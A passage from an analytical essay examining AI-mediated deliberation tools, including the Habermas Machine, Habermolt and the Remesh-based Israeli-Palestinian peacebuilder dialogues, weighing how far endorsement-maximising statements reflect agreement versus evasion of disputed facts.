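Most participants came from an online recruitment site. To test a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. People again endorsed the statements and became less divided.

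Groups that had no contact with each other also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

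The evidence is stronger for the first two rows than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the AI pushed everyone the same way by checking whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive (p = 0.15), and a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The check also can't detect a bias that every group was exposed to equally.

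Citizens' assemblies ordinarily hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not. Participants moved towards wanting fewer prisoners without anyone presenting evidence on, for example, how releasing prisoners early affects crime. The similar shift across separate groups is therefore weak evidence that they moved towards a better-informed view.

### Winning endorsement without settling the facts

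Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking and may write an ill-informed statement if the opinions it is given are ill-informed. The follow-up paper adds that they deliberately set aside the quality of information to focus on combining opinions fairly. The experiments measured whether people endorsed policy statements, not whether the statements were true. In surveys afterwards, participants often reported that they had learned more about the issue, but these reports don't show whether what they had learned was accurate.

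Policy opinions often depend on facts, and a group can agree on a policy by avoiding the fact in dispute. In the worked example, Amir and Colin disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Candidate statements A and C each answer that question, but B doesn't. B wins because nobody has to give up a belief to accept it. Colin can still expect the government to find heavy job losses, and Amir can still expect it to find none.

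Vague wording has the same effect. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. Almost everyone can agree with it because each person has their own idea of what is fair. *Agora* therefore scores quality separately from support. The scoring criteria include whether a statement is specific and whether its claims match the evidence it cites.

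The Habermas Machine has no such check. Its second model was trained only to predict which statements people rank highly and rate as good quality. If a sentence with an accurate figure puts one member off, the system may favor a candidate statement that omits the figure.

In small groups, outside judges found the AI's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

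A successor has provided some evidence of this. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, proposes group statements and ranks other agents' proposals. The researchers compared this procedure with nine other ways of writing a group statement, on ten of the site's deliberations. Two LLMs, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and how specific it was. Three of the ten methods show the pattern:

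| Method | Represents users better than the baseline (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Specificity, 1 to 5 (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one LLM reads the opinions and writes a statement | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade representativeness against specificity, because a statement close to everyone's view has to stay near what they already share. The size of the trade-off depends on which of their two AI judges rated the statements. Asking for specifics made the statement far less representative in the OpenAI model's ratings, but in the Anthropic model's ratings it lowered representativeness by only a few points compared with the agents' own procedure and nearly doubled specificity. With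 ten deliberations and no human judges, it isn't clear which ratings are right.

Habermolt also shows why an agent's approval is a poor substitute for a person's. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Only 8 of 91 users had ever corrected an opinion their agent submitted.

A group statement can describe a factual dispute instead of hiding it. It could say that the group wants a gradual rise in the minimum wage, disagrees about the effect on jobs, and would accept a particular kind of study as evidence. That would be more useful to a reader than B, and Amir and Colin could both still endorse it.

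### Common ground as provisional acceptance

In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. The idea comes from linguistics. Two people can't discuss how fast to raise the minimum wage if they return to jobs in every sentence, so Colin might accept Amir's low estimate for the next half hour to see what follows. The definition also covers statements of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y."

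This is a sensible goal for hostile groups because it doesn't require them to change their beliefs. Officials from two sides could use the same casualty figure to plan hospital beds while each still doubted it. But someone who has accepted a figure provisionally can reject it as soon as it supports a conclusion they dislike, and a false figure can serve as common ground just as well as a true one.

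The definition doesn't quite match what the 2024 experiments measured. Participants reported whether they personally agreed with a statement, not whether they would accept it for the sake of discussion. Each discussion ended with the statement, so nobody observed whether a group could use it as a starting point for anything else.

### The case against agreement without dialogue

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never addressed each other. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that this shouldn't count as deliberation. He points out that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other, so the machine might have produced wording they could accept without affecting the underlying conflict. He also worries that people who think of an AI as neutral will examine its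 statements less critically.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related point that participants only write opinions and evaluate statements, and do both alone, so nobody has to defend a claim against someone who disputes it. Palomo Hernández adds that the design rests on a misreading of Habermas, who thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement but not that they had to reach it. The Habermas Machine's process can't end with a finding that two positions are irreconcilable.

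That last point is partly right. A ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the candidates. But participants also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement, and low ratings would have exposed a false agreement. Palomo Hernández's objection to the choice of questions is easier to address. An LLM generated them from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. As Palomo Hernández accepts, a group could use the same tool on questions it chose itself. Still, the screening may have excluded some of the most bitter disputes from the experiments.

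Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that high rankings can't show how a group came to agree. The members may have considered each other's reasons, or the LLM may have found a framing that all of them could tolerate. Flechtner suggests measuring how closely members' agreement on reasons matches their agreement on policy preferences, before and after they deliberate. A group can do well on this measure while disagreeing, as long as its members understand why they disagree. This would be a better test of reasoning than endorsement, though it would not show whether the reasons are true.

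Because participants don't talk to each other, they can't question each other's factual claims. If Colin writes that a higher minimum wage would destroy a million jobs, Amir can't ask him where he got the number. The system may drop the number from the group statement, but then neither of them learns whether it's right or, if it's wrong, why.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede much of this in their 2026 reply. They accept that private, anonymous mediation does little to build trust or empathy, which may matter a great deal in resolving a conflict. But they argue that it lets people say what they think without worrying how others will react, and that a format without meetings can include far more of the people a decision affects. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to change their view. They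 argue that experiments should test whether people need to meet for an agreement to last.

The reply is stronger on social pressure than on argument. A participant can feel heard and unpressured without ever having met a good objection.

The system also relies on people describing their opinions honestly. A participant who understood how it worked could exaggerate their position to pull the statement towards it, and a faction could coordinate to do the same. This would be a bigger problem among enemies than among the volunteers in Britain, who had little reason to exaggerate.

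### Combining AI with conversation and evidence

An AI can also help people prepare to talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants reflected with a chatbot that asked questions but did not steer them, some reflected alone, and some did neither. Discussions in the chatbot groups were 0.31 standard deviations better than in groups that did not reflect, and 0.27 better than in groups whose members reflected alone. Participants in the chatbot groups justified their arguments more fully and treated counterarguments with more respect. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

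These effects are fairly small, but they suggest that using AI need not mean giving up dialogue. The discussion score, however, measures how people argue, not whether they get the facts right. Flechtner shows that a group can discuss politely without reasoning well. In 1,320 simulated discussions, groups of five LLM agents scored 2.94 on an automated 0-to-4 scale of discussion quality, nearly the same as human participants in a European deliberative poll (2.98). Yet the agents' views started out only about a third as diverse as those of real citizens' assemblies. Even when the agents had instructions on how to deliberate well, discussion raised their score on Flechtner's preferred measure of reasoning by only about 30% as much as it does for people. A mediator that relied on simulated opponents would probably miss some of the disagreement it was supposed to resolve.

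Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose two ways to bring evidence into the process. An AI assistant could answer each participant's questions before the group begins, using a balanced set of sources that people had vetted. Participants could also attach corrections to each other's factual claims, as users do on Community Notes, and the system would show the corrections that won broad support.

The paper tests neither idea. The first, like the jointly checked briefings used in human deliberation, requires opponents to agree on the sources, which is difficult. The second would bring back the veto that kept the corrections about Spencer Pratt's votes off X.

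A direct test would be simple. Researchers could give politically mixed groups a factual question with a checkable answer, such as how unemployment changed after a particular rise in the minimum wage, and compare the Habermas Machine's group statement with the average of the members' private estimates. If the statement was more accurate, the process would be combining knowledge as well as opinions. A statement that gave no figure would also be informative.

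## AI-assisted dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In 2024, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used an AI-assisted process to write joint statements while the war in Gaza was still going on. Konya and colleagues ran the dialogues from April to July with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society organisations. Participants typed their answers on Remesh, an online platform that the United Nations has used for more than 60 dialogues, including one during ceasefire talks in Libya. (Konya works for Remesh and one of his co-authors works for ALLMEP, so both organisations had an interest in a good result.)

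### Three groups of unequal size

Konya and colleagues divided the participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate group because these participants may not fully identify with either side, and a two-way split between Israelis and Palestinians could have marginalised them.

Each group first held its own round, so that it could show the others some good faith before they all met in a joint round. The group that went first would have no such reassurance from the others. The organisers chose the Israeli Jews to go first because they belonged to the more powerful side.

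| Group | Took part in the group's own round | Contributed to the joint round | Voted on all the published joint statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | 70 | 109 | 50 |
| Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 28 | 17 | 14 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| All | | 138 | 71 |

(Participants were anonymous, so most of these are estimates, and the first column includes a few people from other groups.)

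Israeli Jews cast 70% of the final votes. In a simple count, a statement that all of them endorsed and every Palestinian rejected would have had 70% support. The organisers did not want to turn anyone away to balance the numbers, so they used scores that do not depend on a group's size. One was max-min agreement, a statement's approval in the group that likes it least.

Participants also ranked the statements. A first place earned 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on. Konya and colleagues averaged the points within each group and then averaged the three groups:

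$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{G}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{k}\,p_G(s,k)$$

where $p_G(s,k)$ is the share of group $G$ that ranked statement $s$ in place $k$. One Palestinian citizen of Israel thus had about as much influence on this score as seven Israeli Jews. That is fair to the groups, but it makes the results depend heavily on a handful of people.

### One statement from submission to final vote

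The demand that came first was "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages." A statement like this went through six steps:

1. **Submission.** The moderator asks what participants want from world leaders, in words that people from each side have reviewed. Suppose someone types in Arabic that the war must stop now and the hostages must come home. Google Translate produces Hebrew and English versions, and nobody sees who wrote it.
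2. **Votes.** Other participants see a sample of the submissions and say which they agree with. A model predicts the votes they did not cast.
3. **Selection.** Software picks submissions with high max-min agreement or a good score from the Community Notes model.
4. **Rewriting.** A GPT-4 model lists the distinct ideas in the selected submissions and then writes a statement for each one in all three languages. Its instructions are to be concise but not vague, and to keep the participants' tone.
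5. **Review.** Native speakers compare the statements with the original submissions, and a group with members from each side decides whether the wording is fair.
6. **Final vote.** Participants rate every statement on a five-point scale and rank them. This step uses no predicted votes.

For the Community Notes score in step 3, Konya and colleagues replaced "helpful" with "agree". They selected statements whose viewpoint factor $f_s$ and intercept $i_s$ were close enough to an ideal of 0 and 2:

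$$d = \sqrt{f_s^2 + (i_s - 2)^2}$$

Suppose one statement has an intercept of 1.4 and a factor of 0.9, and another has an intercept of 1.2 and a factor of 0.1. The first has more support once viewpoint is set aside, but it appeals much more to one side. The second does better because it is closer to the ideal, at a distance of 0.81 compared with 1.08.

Konya and colleagues assumed that the AI would make mistakes, so they had people check its output and held the final vote without it. That vote could show that a statement only seemed to have support, but it could not recover a good idea that the vote predictions had underrated or GPT-4 had left out, because the idea would not have been in the final vote.

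The wording that voters read also varied by language. One statement urges residents of the region to "demand" an end to occupation in English and Arabic, but only to call for it in Hebrew. Another asks for a fund to support a solution that is "comprehensive" in English, long-term in Hebrew, and both in Arabic. Native speakers had reviewed these versions, and the differences are small. On a contested fact, though, a softer verb in one language could be the reason both sides agree.

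### What all three groups endorsed

| Joint statement (shortened) | Addressed to | Agreement in the group that liked it least |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 93% |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Include civil society in peace discussions | World leaders | 94% |
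| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 90% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 92% |
| Pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 84% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

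These are very high figures for a max-min score. The ceasefire demand was also the clear first choice. Its ranking score of 0.88 requires at least three-quarters of first places, averaged across the groups. Konya and colleagues write that it was "universally ranked first", but if every participant had put it first, its score would have been 1. The order of the other demands is much less certain. Recognising both sides' trauma came second when the researchers repeatedly eliminated the statement with the fewest first places, but last on points.

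The smallest group had only seven voters, so a single dissenter would have reduced its agreement to 86%. All seven must therefore have endorsed the nine statements that scored 90% or more. Their unanimity is weak evidence about anyone else, because even if they had been a random sample, it would be compatible with about 60% support in the population they came from.

The table also contains only statements the organisers wanted to make public. Konya and colleagues published those meant for an outside audience, along with findings from the separate rounds that had helped the joint one. They withheld each group's figures in case someone used them to stir up division. That is understandable during a war, but it prevents outsiders from knowing how many statements failed.

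ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports that Jewish Israelis put more emphasis on building relationships and addressing trauma, and Palestinians on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also split over strategy, with 53% preferring to put public pressure on leaders and 42% preferring to build public support first. The ten statements include both trauma and occupation, so part of the agreement may be each side accepting the other's priority as one item on a list.

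### Justifying the October 7 attack and explaining it

In the separate rounds, participants named their "red lines", meaning acts or words they found unacceptable and that might end the conversation. One of the Israeli Jews' red lines was justifying Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this result, some worried that it would stop anyone from discussing why the attack had happened. The group settled on a distinction between justifying the attack, which meant claiming that it was morally right, and explaining it, which meant giving a neutral account of its causes. Only justifying it crossed the red line. The distinction gave later discussions a useful formula, "I won't justify [X], but an explanation is...".

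People found this framing without the AI. The software selected for agreement, and Israeli Jews already agreed on the original red line, so nothing in the process would have flagged its ambiguity. Someone who expected to be subject to the rule noticed what else it might forbid.

The distinction separates a question of values from questions of fact, such as what Hamas's leaders wanted or how the blockade of Gaza affected support for them. An AI assistant asked why Hamas attacked could also use it, by describing the evidence about causes and making clear that these causes do not excuse the attack.

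An AI assistant would still have to choose which causes to mention first. An answer that began with the blockade might sound to an Israeli like a disguised justification, and one that began with Hamas's ideology might sound to a Palestinian like an excuse for Israel.

Outside the peace movement, many people treat the cause of violence as a justification for it. PSR and Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024) reports a survey from July 2024, the month the dialogues ended. (PSR is the Palestinian centre that later did the fieldwork for the household survey of deaths in Gaza.) About 80% of Palestinians thought suffering under the blockade justified what Hamas did on October 7, and 84% of Israeli Jews thought what Hamas did justified Israel's actions in Gaza since then.

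Some of the other red lines matched less closely than they first appear to. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza objected to calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews closely matched this by saying they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. But Palestinians also objected to anyone who supported the war and saw the Israeli army as moral. The nearest Israeli commitment was not to harm Palestinian civilians, which an Israeli could sincerely keep while believing that the army was moral. Konya and colleagues warn that the paired red lines are not equivalent.

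### The word "occupation"

Konya and colleagues left the word "occupation" out of their own prose to stay neutral, although at least 92% of each group, including at least 46 of the 50 Israeli Jews who voted, had endorsed a statement that used it. The researchers wrote that any political positions in their paper should be those found in the participants' common ground, and by that standard they could have used the word.

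In its summary of the same dialogues, ALLMEP, which is hardly partisan, describes the second group as Palestinians from the "Occupied Palestinian Territories", where Konya and colleagues write "the West Bank and Gaza".

An assistant would do better to use the term and add that the International Court of Justice also uses it but Israel's government disputes that it applies. The case for leaving the term out is that many Israelis reject it, and the paper's readers include people far less conciliatory than the participants.

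Of the ten statements, the one demanding an end to the occupation also comes closest to a contested fact, because people who demand this must accept that there is an occupation.

### Why the agreement may not carry over

The participants had already chosen to work for peace. ALLMEP recruited them through its member organisations. About half of those who contributed to the joint round voted on all the published statements. The wider public was much further apart. In the July 2024 survey, 94% of Palestinians thought Israeli Jews were untrustworthy, and 86% of Israeli Jews thought the same of Palestinians. In the same survey, 87% of Palestinians but only 48% of Israelis supported a permanent ceasefire with the release of the Israeli hostages and Palestinian prisoners. The peacebuilders' demand doesn't mention prisoners, but its max-min score of 92% is much higher than the 48% for the survey's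 proposal.

The study had no control group, and participants did not vote on the joint statements before the dialogue, so the process may have created agreement or revealed agreement that already existed. Revealing it could still be valuable, because many people at the time doubted that the two sides shared any common ground. Konya and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually reach 60–95% support for their recommendations, but those are overall figures for different people and different questions.

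The AI's clearest contribution was speed. Summarising the submissions took hours, whereas negotiating a summary among several parties can take months. Some participants valued the anonymity, and one reported sharing openly "without fear of being judged". Others found the live session too fast or missed being able to "see each other's faces". Critics of the Habermas Machine also object to its lack of face-to-face contact.

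Almost all of the statements express demands or values. None is a claim about a death toll or about who was responsible for a particular attack. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people agree more easily on abstract statements and suggest measuring how concrete each statement is.

Adding detail can increase support, however. In the July 2024 survey, 21% of Israeli Jews supported a two-state solution in general, but 25% supported a detailed peace package based on one. Support rose to 61% when the package also required both sides to fight incitement in school textbooks. Negotiators can win people over by adding terms they want, but they can't offer either side a different death toll in return for a concession.

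### Later dialogues and polls

ALLMEP has since used the approach with more people, but these uses don't settle whether it works between hostile publics. According to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in a dialogue in June 2025, presumably also willingly. ALLMEP has also run dialogues and polls with representative samples of the two publics, but it still describes cross-border dialogue between them as an aspiration.

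ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports polling of the general public in which 74% of Israelis "support or would accept" regional normalisation and the establishment of a Palestinian state, and 81% of Palestinians "can accept" a similar agreement. Other pollsters' results are much less encouraging. Gallup found that 33% of adults in the West Bank and East Jerusalem supported a two-state solution in 2025 and 55% opposed it, and that a majority in Israel also opposed it. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) found that 26% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority in March 2026.

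These results don't necessarily conflict. The polls covered different populations, and ALLMEP asked about a regional deal, which offers Israelis something in return. "Would accept" is also a much weaker standard than "support". ALLMEP campaigns for such a deal, so it has a reason to prefer the weaker standard, though that may be the right one for ending a war. Anyone who measures whether both sides accept an assistant's answer will also have to choose between these standards, and a small change in the question could produce a very different result.

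Another approach includes the views of people who would never join a dialogue. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) used Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to search reports of representative opinion polls for Israeli and Palestinian arguments about eight clauses of a possible agreement. People checked every argument against its source. The researchers then gave each argument a starting weight equal to the share of the population that held it, so one held by 69% started at 0.69, and ranked the possible agreements. No Israelis or Palestinians voted on the result. The checks established that people held these views, but not that the views were accurate, so a widely held false belief would also have started with a high weight.
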